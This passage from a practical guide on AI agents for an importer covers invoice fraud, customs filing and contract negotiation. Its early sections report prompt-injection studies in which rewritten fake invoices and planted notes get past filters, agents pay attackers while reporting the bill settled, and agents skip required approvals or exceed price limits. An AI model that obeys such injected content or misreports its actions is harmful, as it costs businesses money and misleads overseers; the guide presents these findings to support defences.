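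Rewriting the attacks made filters, which try to remove injected text before the agent reads it, much less effective. On OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the PIGuard filter stopped all the fixed attacks but let 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeed. With another filter, DataFilter, the attack success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and newer ones resist better. With PIGuard in place, rewritten attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-v4-Pro in 8.2% of all cases and 13.2% of banking cases, which is still high for an agent that pays invoices every day.

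One banking run shows why the PIGuard filter failed. The user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. In the fixed attack, the bill contained an obvious command addressed to an AI assistant, and PIGuard removed it. The rewritten attack was just a bill with a tiny fee payable to the attacker's account. No sentence in it read as an explicit command, so PIGuard passed it on unchanged. The agent paid the attacker and told the user that the bill was settled.

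The agent had paid the bill in the file, as the user asked. A better filter for commands wouldn't solve this problem, because a genuine supplier that had changed banks might send almost the same words. For the lamp importer, the signs of fraud would be outside the document. There would be no matching order or delivery, and the bank account wouldn't be in the supplier file.

Ma and colleagues also found that vague requests were more dangerous. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, rewritten attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user specified the whole task, and in 54.2% where the user left the choice of action to the document. The second figure comes from only 24 cases, but the difference makes sense, because a false invoice can influence far fewer of the agent's decisions when the request is "Pay the lamp supplier $50,000 for order 1043" than when it is "deal with whatever is in the accounts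 inbox".

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, tried a different defence on ten models. Their software turns every outside document into an image before the model sees it. Models learn to follow instructions mostly from text, so a command in a picture should have less force. To test this, the researchers combined two automated attack methods with the work of seven human experts, who spent 144 hours attacking agents on banking tasks. They counted a task as compromised if any of the attacks they had collected worked on it:

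| Model | Document as text | Document as image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

These figures are worst-case because the attacker gets many attempts at each task. The image greatly helped some models but made little difference to the two strongest or to Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

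The human experts repeatedly used invoices, writing a short, plausible bill with the attacker's request at the bottom. On one combination of task and goal, this worked against all four models the experts attacked, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and against three of them when the invoice was an image. Claude Opus 4.7 often resisted more elaborate messages that claimed special authority, but the plain invoice worked against it. This shows that the format of an ordinary business document can help an attack on a strong model. Because the invoice still contained a request, it is weaker evidence than AutoDojo's bill that an attack needs no command.

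The figure for Claude Haiku 4.5 also depends on its instructions. Zhang and colleagues told the model that it had enough information to act and shouldn't ask for clarification. Under the default instructions, no attacks succeeded in the trials they report, and the model often put off payments when the details were unclear. A company that tells its payment agent to stop asking questions may be removing one of its better protections.

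An attacker can also try to make the agent overlook a fraud. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) contains 155 attacks built around "skills", reusable packages of instructions and files that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. In one, the agent must compare a set of invoices with a supplier list and purchase orders and report the suspicious ones. Several invoices have the wrong bank account. The attacker plants a note that explains these away as leftovers from a change of bank that someone has already reviewed, and alters the skill to instruct the agent to take the note into account. The attack succeeds if the agent leaves any of those invoices out of an otherwise plausible report.

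Across all 155 attacks, the success rate ranged from 15.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code to 50.3% for GLM-5.1 in Codex. The invoice case is one of 25 attacks that exploit misplaced trust in background material, which succeeded 58.7% of the time on average. Importers should control who can edit the agent's instructions and reference files as strictly as who can edit the supplier file.

### Which defences help

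Many defences try to separate data from instructions, so that the model doesn't follow instructions in the documents it reads. This is worth doing because it stops crude attacks with little effort, but it fails when the attack is a false statement of fact. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails for *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, and in one version the clause was a claim that the assistant already had authority to act. Two widely used filters could hardly tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 where guessing scores 0.5.

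Training a model to resist prompt injection didn't help either. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 sent unauthorised replies to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority, while a version trained against prompt injection did so for 88.2%.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that part of the problem has no general solution. If a true claim and a false one look the same to the agent and it can't check them, it must treat them alike, so it will either act on some false claims or reject some true ones. An agent that ignored everything suppliers wrote about their bank accounts would be safe from this fraud, but it would keep paying into accounts that suppliers had closed. But the argument applies only to claims the agent can't verify, and a new bank account can be verified by phone.

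Turning documents into images could make an agent more likely to miscopy account numbers when it makes payments. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly copied 92.7% of the items containing digits, email addresses or web links from images, compared with 100% from text, and long runs of digits caused many of the errors. The method also doesn't help with scanned invoices, which are already images.

A fixed payee list lets the payment program send money only to accounts in the supplier file, so it doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack. Ma and colleagues didn't test such a list, but they tested a similar defence called ROPE, which blocks a payment if the account number came from an outside document and not from the user. With ROPE, attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time for every type of request, and the agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by at most 7 percentage points. CaMeL, which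 also tracks where each value came from, was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

For a company, a payee list should be less disruptive than blocking every account number that comes from a document. The importer confirms the supplier's account once and can then pay every later invoice without copying the number again. The list won't catch an inflated price, a duplicate invoice or a bill for lamps that never arrived, because those payments all go to the right account. Fraudsters also have a reason to attack the list, so the agent that reads invoices must not be able to edit it.

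Changes to the list need a person's approval. Some evidence suggests that models follow such a rule when it is clearly stated. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents email threads that mixed a permitted task with an unapproved message to an outsider. GPT-5.4 sent the message in 34% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%, but neither sent it once the user had said that outside messages needed approval. The same instruction reduced GPT-5.2's rate from 65% to 12%, which is still too high to rely on the instruction alone. In SkillSafetyBench, general safety advice was less effective. It reduced successful attacks from 25 to 18 out of 60, but also reduced completed tasks from 20 to 15. Software that blocked risky tool calls didn't reduce successful attacks. It couldn't have caught the planted note about bank accounts, because leaving an invoice out of a report isn't a risky tool call.

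Suppose an invoice arrives with the right order number, the right price and a new bank account, along with a note that the finance director has already approved the change. A filter would probably pass it, and the model might well treat it as genuine. The payment program blocks the payment because the account isn't on the list, and the agent sends the request to a person. If that person approves it because the invoice looks correct and the note mentions the director, the importer still loses $50,000. The approval form should therefore require the approver to enter the name of the person they called at the supplier and the number they used, and the program should reject any number that appears only on the new invoice.

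## Prepare and file a customs declaration

The lamps have a matching order and invoice, are on a ship to the United States, and now need a customs declaration. Under the mandate, the importer's agent may draft the customs entry but may not sign or submit it. Much of the draft is copied information, such as the ship's name and the number of cartons, but the tariff code, value, country of origin and importer of record require judgment.

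### The tariff code

A tariff code classifies goods for duty. The first six digits come from the Harmonized System, which nearly all trading countries use. The United States adds two digits that set the duty rate and two more for statistics, so a US entry needs a ten-digit code.

Suppose the tariff has one six-digit code for all LED table lamps and then splits them by material, with a duty of 10% on lamps "of metal" and 4% on "other" lamps. These rates are invented, but the real US tariff also separates table lamps by material after the sixth digit. The importer's lamp has a steel base and a glass body. On $50,000 of these lamps, the duty is $5,000 if they are classified as "of metal" and $2,000 if they are classified as "other".

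Customs officials and importers choose between codes by applying a fixed set of rules in order. They start with the wording of the tariff and its legal notes. If a product combines materials and the wording doesn't settle the matter, they look for the material that gives the product its "essential character", based on factors such as weight, cost and what each part does. If no material does, they choose the code that comes last in numerical order among those they are considering.

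To justify the 4% code, the importer would want a bill of materials showing that glass makes up most of the lamp's weight and cost, and a drawing or sample showing that the glass body holds the lamp together while the steel is only a base plate. Published rulings in which CBP treated similar lamps as glass would also help a lot. The 10% code would be right if a steel base and stem supported the other parts and the glass were just a replaceable shade. An invoice line that reads "LED table lamp, glass/metal, 2,000 pcs" doesn't support either code.

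Suppliers often print a tariff code on the invoice. The agent should use it as a starting point and verify it, because the supplier may have used its own country's export code, which matches the US code only in the first six digits. The supplier also doesn't owe the duty if the code is wrong.

### The value

The usual customs value is the price the buyer pays for the goods, plus certain costs not included in that price. One is an "assist", something the buyer gives the supplier free or at a reduced price to help make the goods. If the importer bought a $10,000 mould and lent it to the factory to make 10,000 lamps, the mould adds $1 to the value of each lamp, so the importer should declare $52,000 for this shipment.

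The supplier's invoice is still correct at $50,000, since the supplier never paid for the mould. An agent that compares the invoice with the contract will find perfect agreement and then declare too little. It needs to check the importer's own purchases for moulds, tools and foreign design work, or ask the purchasing department. (The calculations below leave the mould out.)

The US customs value excludes international freight if the papers show it separately, while the EU value includes transport as far as the EU border. An agent that works for both the importer and its German subsidiary therefore can't use one formula. If the supplier grants a volume rebate after the lamps have arrived, the agent can't deduct it from the declared US value, because US law disregards such later reductions.

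### The country of origin

The agent has already found that the invoice listed Vietnam as the origin of lamps made in China. For ordinary US purposes, goods originate in the last country where work turned them into something with a new name, character or use. Trade agreements have their own tests, so a lamp can have one origin for claiming a reduced duty rate and another for all other purposes.

An agent should verify the details on an invoice before copying them into a declaration. In *United States v. Golden Ship Trading* (2001), an importer of T-shirts declared the Dominican Republic as their origin because the exporter had given it, but the real origin was China. The US Court of International Trade found the importer negligent because it hadn't tried to verify what the exporter told it. An agent that copies "VN" from an invoice as the country of origin without checking it makes the same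 mistake.

### The importer of record

The importer of record must be the owner or buyer of the goods, or a licensed customs broker whom one of them appoints. The importer-of-record field used to be easy to fill in for a company that imports its own lamps.

Filing a customs declaration became harder in 2026. Executive Order 14411 (Federal Register, 2026) called for importers of record to be correctly identified. In August, U.S. Customs and Border Protection announced that inaccurate information on Form 5106, which registers an importer, could lead it to void the importer's number immediately. An outdated address on that form could therefore stop the lamps at the port even if the entry has no errors.

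According to Newsroom America's *CBP to Require CTPAT Validation for Foreign Importers of Record* (2026), an interim rule that CBP published on November 6 will require foreign importers to be validated under CTPAT, a customs security programme in which officers visit the company, before they can enter goods on their own behalf. Importers without this validation will have to file through a broker that has it. CBP justified the rule by citing its audits, which found $1.16 billion in revenue lost from foreign importers since January 2020, of which it had recovered about 3%.

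The rule also affects American importers, because every entry gets a new checkbox for whether the importer of record is a "U.S. IOR". The definition depends mainly on ownership, so an agent should not tick the box just because a company has a US address. US citizens or permanent residents who count as beneficial owners must hold at least 51% of the company, unless it directly owns significant US real property free of debt. A beneficial owner is someone who has substantial control of the company or at least 25% of it.

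Suppose the lamp importer is a Delaware company. Its American founder holds 40%, a foreign investor holds 45%, and fifteen American employees hold 1% each. Americans own 55% of the shares, but on a literal reading the employees aren't beneficial owners, so only the founder's 40% counts. The truthful answer may well be "no", and the agent couldn't learn that from the order, the invoice or the shipping papers.

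The agent must not answer this question without documents. A person should settle it once from the share register and company charter, and the copying program should use that answer until the ownership changes. If the answer is missing, the program should hold the entry rather than leave the box empty, because CBP might read an empty box as an answer.

Brokers have to make the same check. Before filing for a client, a broker must review records such as charters and financial statements, and keep them for five years. If the client doesn't qualify, a broker without CTPAT validation has to stop filing for it. CBP previously relied on licensing penalties capped at $30,000, but it is changing its guidelines so that it can also pursue brokers under the main customs penalty statute. The importer should expect its broker to ask for ownership papers, and should not authorize the agent to vouch for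 them.

The rule takes effect on January 5, 2027, so it will apply when the lamps ordered on January 4 arrive. However, brokers may ask for extra time until May 6. The STAT Trade Times' *AfA urges CBP to delay new foreign importer rules* (2026) reported that the Airforwarders Association wants CBP to wait until July.

### Reasonable care and penalties

Under 19 USC 1484, the importer of record must use "reasonable care" when it declares the value, classification and duty rate. The statute doesn't define the phrase. CBP publishes a long list of questions for importers to ask themselves, such as whether they have a reliable procedure for classifying goods and whether they consulted an expert. An importer that gives a customs lawyer or broker all the facts and follows the advice has done much of what it needs to do to show reasonable care.

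Replacing the expert with a language model would be a mistake, because the model has no licence to lose and the importer can't call it as a witness to explain its advice. The importer can instead show what evidence the model collected, how the importer tested the model, and who reviewed its answer.

19 USC 1592 penalizes false statements and omissions that are material, meaning they could affect CBP's decisions. Suppose the importer declared a 4% rate for the lamps when the right rate was 10%, underpaying $3,000, and the lamps would sell for $70,000 in the United States. That $70,000 is their domestic value under the law.

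| Level of fault | Most CBP can charge if duty was lost | For the lamps | Most CBP can charge if no duty was lost | For the lamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence: a failure to use reasonable care | Twice the lost duty | $6,000 | 20% of dutiable value | $10,000 |
| Gross negligence: knowing or wantonly disregarding the facts, with indifference to the duty to get them right | Four times the lost duty | $12,000 | 40% of dutiable value | $20,000 |
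| Fraud: a knowing false statement | The domestic value | $70,000 | The domestic value | $70,000 |

The domestic value also caps the penalty at the two lower levels. The importer owes the missing $3,000 on top of any penalty, and owes it even if it took reasonable care.

The maximum penalty for negligence can be higher for a wrong country of origin that doesn't change the duty ($10,000) than for a wrong code that costs the government $3,000 in duty. So a company can't protect itself by telling its agent to pick whichever answer results in the most duty. CBP often accepts less than the maximum, and usually much less if the importer reports the error before an investigation begins.

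When an importer is accused of negligence, the government only has to prove that the false statement happened. The importer then has to prove that negligence didn't cause it. For gross negligence, the government must prove every element of the violation, and for fraud it must do so with clear and convincing evidence. An importer whose agent kept no record of why it chose the 4% code would struggle to prove that it wasn't negligent, even if the choice was sensible.

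Clerical errors and honest mistakes of fact aren't violations unless they form part of a pattern of negligence. Congress added that an electronic system's unintentional repetition of an initial clerical error isn't by itself such a pattern. If the agent typed $2.50 instead of $25.00 and the software reused the figure in ten later entries, the importer could try this defence. It would probably fail for the tariff code, because CBP's regulations limit clerical errors to slips of arithmetic or copying, and choosing glass over metal is a judgment. An invented country of origin isn't clearly a slip or a judgment, and an importer shouldn't count on a court calling it a typing error.

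The importer's culpability depends as much on what it knew as on what the agent did. A company that tested its agent, had a broker review unusual goods and still got one code wrong has a decent case that it wasn't negligent. If an audit showed that the agent was guessing countries of origin and the company kept using it, CBP could argue for gross negligence. If a manager set the agent to find the lowest duty and knew that the resulting codes were false, the company couldn't defend itself against a fraud claim by blaming the software.

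### When to ask for a binding ruling

An importer can ask CBP to decide the tariff code before the goods arrive. CBP charges nothing and usually answers a simple classification request within about 30 days. The answer binds CBP for goods that match the description.

For a single shipment of lamps, $3,000 of duty is at stake, and a broker's written advice may be enough. If the importer buys 2,000 lamps a month, the difference is $36,000 a year, and the maximum penalty for negligence on a year of wrong entries is $72,000. At that volume, a ruling is well worth the wait if the evidence is mixed. The importer gains little by asking for one if CBP has already ruled on several nearly identical lamps or if both codes have the same rate.

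The agent can draft the ruling request, which must include the bill of materials, drawings, the intended use and any inconvenient facts. If the request describes "a glass lamp" but omits its steel stem, the ruling won't protect the importer. CBP publishes its rulings, so the importer should ask for confidential treatment of anything it wouldn't want a competitor to read.

The ruling may go against the importer, which then has to use the 10% code. But ignoring the classification question can be worse. In *United States v. Optrex America* (2008), the importer's lawyer had warned it about the classification of its display panels and suggested asking for a ruling. The importer didn't ask for one, and the Court of International Trade found it negligent.

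If the lamps will arrive before the ruling does, the importer should file under the code its evidence best supports. If it pays 10% and later learns that 4% was right, it can correct the entry before CBP finalises the duty, or protest within 180 days afterwards. Ordinary rulings cover only future transactions, so the formal route for goods that have already arrived is to request "internal advice".

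### How well models choose tariff codes

Two benchmarks from 2025 suggest that assigning tariff codes is one of the weaker parts of an agent's work. *ATLAS*, published by Yuvraj and Devarakonda in September, tests models on CBP rulings. Its best model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained on such rulings, got all ten digits of the code right in 40% of cases and the first six in 57.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking got all ten right in 25%.

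Based on the two scores, about 30% of the model's answers with the correct first six digits had an error in the last four. For the lamps, those last four digits determine whether the rate is 4% or 10%. Some of the errors would not have changed the duty, because the final two digits are used only for statistics.

*HSCodeComp*, which Yang, Lan and colleagues published in October 2025, tests agents that can search for information on 632 products with the messy descriptions that sellers write for online shops. The best agent found the right ten-digit code for 46.8% of the products, and human experts did so for 95.0%. Giving the agents more computation per product didn't help.

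Models have improved a great deal since then, and a current one would very likely score higher on both tests. The tests are also harder than most companies' daily work, because they are made from rulings, which importers tend to request when a code is doubtful. An importer that has bought the same lamp for three years already knows its code. But rulings are public, so newer models may have seen the answers in training, which could inflate their scores.

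The importer should run its own test. It could take fifty products for which it has a ruling or a broker's reasoned opinion, remove the codes, and score the agent separately at six, eight and ten digits. The eight-digit score is the one that matters for ordinary duty. The importer should also check the agent's reasons for its correct answers, because an agent that classifies a lamp as glass only because the invoice lists glass first could misclassify the next lamp.

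For goods it has bought before, the agent should leave classification to a program that looks up the code in a product list approved by the broker. The list should also record which version of the product each approval covers. For new goods, the model can read the technical file and write down the facts that determine the tariff code, such as materials, weights and uses. It can then propose a code and the strongest alternative, and a broker can choose. If a supplier changes a lamp's stem from glass to steel, for example, the program should treat the lamp as a new product.

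### What UPS automated

UPS reported a much more encouraging figure. The share of packages it cleared through customs without human review rose from 21% to 90% between March and September 2025, according to PYMNTS's *UPS Automates 90% of Daily Customs Clearances With AI Agents* (2026). The article appeared in August 2026, but it relies on remarks by the company's chief executive, Carol Tomé, in AlphaStreet's *United Parcel Service, inc (UPS) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

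Tomé told investors that in March, 13,000 packages a day coming into the United States needed clearance, and technology cleared about 21% of them without manual intervention. In September, 112,000 a day needed clearance, and technology cleared 90% of them that way. The percentages therefore exclude packages that UPS brought into the country without needing clearance.

UPS handled nearly nine times as many packages a day in September as in March with about the same amount of manual work. People still had to deal with about 11,200 packages a day in September, compared with roughly 10,300 in March, even though the percentage needing manual work fell sharply.

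The mix of packages had changed too. On August 29, 2025, the United States ended the exemption that let in most shipments worth $800 or less without duty. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Indefinite Suspension of the De Minimis Exemption for Merchandise* (2026) later made the change indefinite for everything except international mail. Many of the new packages were presumably cheap consumer goods with simple paperwork, so some of the rise from 21% to 90% may have come from easier packages, though it is hard to tell how much.

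Tomé credited "agentic AI" with streamlining formal entries, but attributed the 90% to technology in general, which could include ordinary software that looks up known products. The remaining 10% needed a lot of help, and many came from private individuals who hadn't supplied the required information. UPS staff had to phone them, sometimes more than once. The Spokesman-Review reported on a customer whose packages got stuck at a major UPS hub.

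These figures don't measure whether the codes were right. "Cleared" means that CBP let the package in, and CBP can question the code long afterwards. UPS also advertises that 97% of its shipments clear customs on the first day, but that too measures speed, and those shipments could include lamps entered under the wrong code. The UPS figures show that a large broker can automate most of the work of filing, which doesn't contradict the benchmarks. The lamp importer still has to find out how often its own codes are wrong.

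### Who may run the agent

UPS has a customs broker's licence, which most AI companies lack. A US company, or its employees acting for it, may file the company's own declarations without one. Anyone who does "customs business" for others needs a licence, and by statute this includes preparing any part of a document meant for filing with CBP. Someone who intentionally does this work without a licence risks a penalty of up to $10,000 per transaction. An unlicensed vendor could therefore break the law by preparing a customer's entries with software that the customer could lawfully use itself.

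CBP applied this to an AI platform in ruling HQ H350722, dated January 16, 2026. An unlicensed foreign company ran a website where importers could upload shipping documents and find a broker. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Clarifies Limits for Importer Services Tech Platforms* describes CBP's view of each service.

CBP allowed the company to match importers with brokers because the company didn't decide what information the broker needed or send anything to CBP. But it objected to some of the related arrangements. The importer and broker must sign the power of attorney, which authorises the broker to act, directly with each other. A fee tied to the broker's entry may also break the rules. And because the platform hosted the chat between importers and brokers, brokers could expose confidential client information to the company.

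CBP did not allow the company's tool to read shipping documents and fill in entry data. Diaz Trade Law's *Even AI Needs A License* (2026) quotes the reason: "an unlicensed entity cannot decide what data should appear on an entry". Selecting the invoice total from a page and entering it in the value field is such a decision, whether a clerk or a program makes it. CBP would still have refused if the company had rented the tool from someone else.

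CBP had already reached this conclusion in 2009 about a contractor that used text recognition on shipping documents. Later, a licensed broker asked whether an unlicensed foreign company could extract data and type it into the broker's system, with no way to transmit anything to CBP. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Reiterates Limitation on Entry Preparation Work by Non-Brokers* reports that CBP found the plan very close to the 2009 case, and International Trade Insights' *CBP Further Defines Customs Business in New Ruling* (2023) confirms that CBP refused to allow it. So hiring a broker doesn't solve the problem if the broker passes the work to an unlicensed AI company, because the broker has to run and supervise the tool itself.

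CBP ruled that a tool that suggests only the first six digits of a tariff code isn't doing customs business. A tool that suggests eight or ten digits to importers who have hired a broker through the same platform is doing customs business, because it directs how they prepare the entry. Law firms differ on how far this goes. Diaz Trade Law treats anything beyond six digits as generally needing a licence. Finn (2026), in *CBP Ruling Clarifies Customs Business, Addresses AI*, leaves a little more room for a tool that gives general guidance, has no link to broker services and carries a meaningful disclaimer. A vendor would be unwise to rely on this looser reading. For the lamps, the first six digits are of limited use because they don't determine the duty.

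The company had also certified and submitted Form 5106 for new importers. CBP held that only a licensed broker may do this for someone else, which Finn notes CBP had never explicitly said before. CBP now voids importer numbers over errors in that form, so importers should want to know exactly who filled it in.

The ruling was based on the missing licence. A licensed broker may let software do most of the work, as UPS does, so long as the broker takes responsibility for it. Diaz Trade Law therefore overstates the ruling when it concludes that AI "cannot replace U.S. brokers".

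It is harder to say whether an importer can subscribe to a vendor's agent and use it only for its own entries. In the ruling, CBP treated the platform as the one preparing the entry even though importers uploaded their own documents, so the fact that the importer is filing for itself may not be enough. It probably matters who decides which data goes in which field. A general-purpose model looks like ordinary office software if the importer's staff write those rules and check the result, while a ready-made "customs entry agent" with the rules built in looks much more like the platform. An importer that wants certainty can have its broker operate the agent, or ask CBP to rule on the arrangement.

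The same limit can affect corporate groups, because the exemption covers only a company acting solely for itself, and a sister company is a separate legal entity. CBP's regulations let one company in a group help another with compliance, but not prepare or file its documents. If the lamp importer's parent uses one agent to handle declarations for six US subsidiaries, it needs to involve a licensed broker.

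The mandate should address powers of attorney separately. A power of attorney lets a broker bind the importer on multiple customs entries, so it can do more damage than any single order. The agent may fill in the company's name and address, but an officer of the importer should sign the form and send it directly to the broker.

### Filing in the EU

The German subsidiary works under different rules. There is no EU-wide requirement for a broker's licence, although member states may set conditions for representatives. The capacity in which the representative acts matters most, because it determines who owes the duty.

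In direct representation, the broker files in the subsidiary's name and on its behalf, so the subsidiary is the declarant and owes the duty. In indirect representation, the broker files in its own name but on the subsidiary's behalf, so the broker is the declarant and both companies owe the duty. If an indirect representative uses the wrong code and underpays by €3,000, German customs can collect the whole amount from either company. Brokers usually charge more for taking that risk and may ask for security.

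The closest US equivalent to indirect representation is a broker that agrees to be the importer of record, which most brokers prefer not to do. An importer that hires an ordinary broker under a power of attorney stays liable for the duty, much like the subsidiary in direct representation.

The EU declaration records the type of representation as one digit, 2 for direct and 3 for indirect. An agent can easily enter the wrong one, because the shipping papers name the broker in both cases. Under the Union Customs Code, a representative that doesn't state that it is acting for someone else, or that has no authority to do so, counts as acting for itself. A broker whose agent omits the digit could therefore become the only declarant for another company's lamps.

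The contract between the subsidiary and the broker sets the status, so the copying program should take it from the contract and never from the model's reading of the invoice. The subsidiary also has to give the broker correct facts. Under the same code, anyone who supplies false information for a declaration, and knew or should have known it was false, can also become liable for the unpaid duty.

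The EU's version of a binding ruling, called binding tariff information, also differs from the American one in that it normally lasts three years and binds the holder as well as customs. Once the subsidiary has a decision for its lamps, it must cite the decision in each declaration it covers, even if it later thinks of a code with a lower duty. The program can store the decision's number and expiry date with the product, and stop using the code when the decision expires.

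## Negotiate and sign a contract

A customs entry has a definite moment of filing, but a contract can form in the middle of a conversation.

### How an agent accepts without signing

A reply of "Yes, please" to a supplier's offer is probably enough to make a contract. Courts ask how a message would look to a reasonable person in the recipient's place, so a less explicit reply can also count as acceptance. In *South West Terminal v Achter* (2023), a Canadian grain buyer texted a farmer a photo of a contract and asked him to confirm it. The farmer replied with a thumbs-up emoji, and later argued that he meant only that he had received the text. The court held him to the contract and awarded the buyer about C$82,000. One reason was that he had confirmed earlier deals with replies such as "ok" and "yup". An agent that answers every draft with "Looks good, thanks!" creates the same kind of history.

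A click on "I agree" usually binds the buyer if the page gives reasonable notice of the terms. US courts are less willing to enforce terms when a website only links to them and treats any further use as consent. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial* (2022), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce terms that a website had mentioned in tiny grey type near a "continue" button. It is unclear how a court would apply the notice requirement to an agent, which may read the page's code and find the link whatever its size or colour. A supplier could reasonably argue that the agent had better notice than a person would have.

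When one company's software orders directly from another's, it can be unclear when the contract is formed. Suppose the agent sends an order for 2,000 lamps, and the supplier's system returns an order number. If the supplier had already made a firm offer, the order is the acceptance, and the contract exists before the number comes back. Otherwise the order is normally the offer, and the number may be an acceptance or just a receipt, depending on the supplier's terms and past practice. The importer should specify in its framework contract when an order becomes binding. Each order, like each payment, should also carry a unique reference that stays the same on retries, so that the agent doesn't buy the lamps twice.

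None of these routes needs a signature in a sale under the CISG, because Article 11 of the convention requires no particular form.

### Wording that holds a contract back

Negotiators often mark their drafts "subject to contract". In English law, that phrase creates a strong presumption that nobody is bound until both sides sign a formal document. Its effect is less settled in the United States, where courts look for a clear statement that a party doesn't intend to be bound yet and also consider the parties' conduct. The importer should therefore write the condition out in full: "This message is part of a negotiation. No agreement binds us until our head of purchasing signs the final document."

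The gateway should add this sentence to every negotiating email so that the model can't leave it out. A condition that requires only "written approval" is weaker, because an email from the agent is also in writing. The condition should name a person and a method of approval that the agent can't use.

The wording fails if the company acts as though it already has a contract. In *RTS Flexible Systems v Molkerei Alois Müller* (2010), a dairy company and a maker of packaging machines had a draft contract that would not take effect until both had signed and exchanged copies. They never did, but the work went ahead and the dairy paid for much of it. The UK Supreme Court held that they had made a contract and waived the signing requirement. The lamp importer would risk the same result if its agent started ordering at the new price before the new contract was signed, so the gateway should block those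 orders too.

A standard footer also won't override a plain message above it. If the agent writes "We accept, please start production", the supplier has a good argument that the importer dropped the condition.

### How well models bargain

An agent that avoids accidental acceptance still has to get a good price without exceeding its limit. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and houses. The buyer knew the retail price and its budget, while the seller knew the retail and wholesale prices. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself, at five budget levels.

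Buyers broke their budgets at rates from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. They did this only when the budget was below the retail price. Sellers also sold below cost, at rates of up to 7.91%.

Newer models are much better at respecting a simple price limit. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,800 negotiations each against a programmed counterparty. Serious violations, such as agreeing to a price beyond the agent's limit, occurred in at most 2.06% of any model's negotiations, and seven models had none.

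A realistic mandate sets more than one limit. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on consumer deals such as refunds and rent deposits. Each agent had one threshold for offers it could accept alone and a lower one it could never go below. For offers between the two, it had to ask the simulated user, who sometimes tightened the limit partway through. In 48% of the agreements, the agent breached at least one duty to the user. Models skipped a required approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations. When the user had tightened the limit, 13% of later agreements met only the old limit.

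Liu didn't test the leading commercial models and switched off or limited reasoning in the models tested, so a company using a stronger agent should see fewer failures. The result with a changed limit is still a useful warning. If the head of purchasing cuts the maximum price during a negotiation, the company needs to update the gateway at once, because the model may keep using the old figure.

The agents revealed their clients' limits more often than they violated them. In one of Liu's cases, an internet company offered a $140 credit. The agent asked for $165 but said its client would complain to the authorities unless they agreed on at least $145, and the company settled at $145. Depending on the model, agents revealed the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. Liu programmed the counterparty to exploit every such slip. Current AI counterparties often fail to do this, but a human salesperson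 would notice.

A bigger budget can also weaken an agent's bargaining. The buyer agents that Zhu and colleagues tested won smaller discounts when they had more to spend, and the discounts differed by nearly 9 percentage points between budget levels. Some agents told the seller they had a generous budget and then paid more than the retail price.

The importer should therefore give the model a target price for the deal and keep the highest acceptable price in the gateway, where the model can't see it and so can't reveal it. The gateway can reject an offer above that price without telling the model how far above it was. The importer loses a little flexibility, since the agent may reject an offer that a person would have accepted, but the agent can send the best rejected offer to the head of purchasing.

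#### Settling too early or too late

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, talked to the businesses' agents and paid for an order. In a test of whether the order of proposals mattered, the customers' agents chose the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time. Several models almost never waited to compare it with others.

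Customers' total benefit, meaning the value of suitable orders minus the prices paid, fell when searches returned 100 results instead of three. It fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 44% with GPT-5, though the researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

These results come from 2025 models choosing tacos, but the remedy takes so little effort that a lamp buyer should use it anyway. The agent can ask three suppliers for quotes by Friday, and the gateway can hold back any acceptance until then. A fixed program can then rank the quotes by total cost, including freight and duty.

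More recent models bargain over the first quote. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) has models run a simulated business for a year. Their negotiation scores ranged from 0.596 for Kimi K2.6 to 0.811 for Claude Opus 4.7, while accepting the supplier's first price would have scored 0.50.

Agents can also haggle for too long. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared models in supply-chain bargaining with a theoretical rational bargainer. The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time but took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 for the rational bargainer. After losses from delay, the models' deals delivered 66.2% of the possible gain, compared with 96.4% for the rational bargainer. If the importer needs the lamps on a ship by a certain date, it should give its agent a deadline as well as a target price.

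#### Stronger and weaker models

Agents that close nearly every deal can still get very different prices. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro both closed more than 99% of the possible deals. In the deals it closed, Claude won 69.9% of the range between the two sides' limits, and Doubao won 52.3%. If the lamp supplier would accept as little as $22 per lamp and the importer would pay as much as $27, the importer would pay about $23.51 with Claude's share and $24.39 with Doubao's. On 2,000 lamps, the difference is $1,760.

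Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents trade real belongings for 69 of the company's employees in December 2025. Each employee got a $100 budget, and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded on Slack without checking any deal with them. In one market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, which the employees then carried out. Anthropic also ran three parallel markets for comparison. In two of these, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

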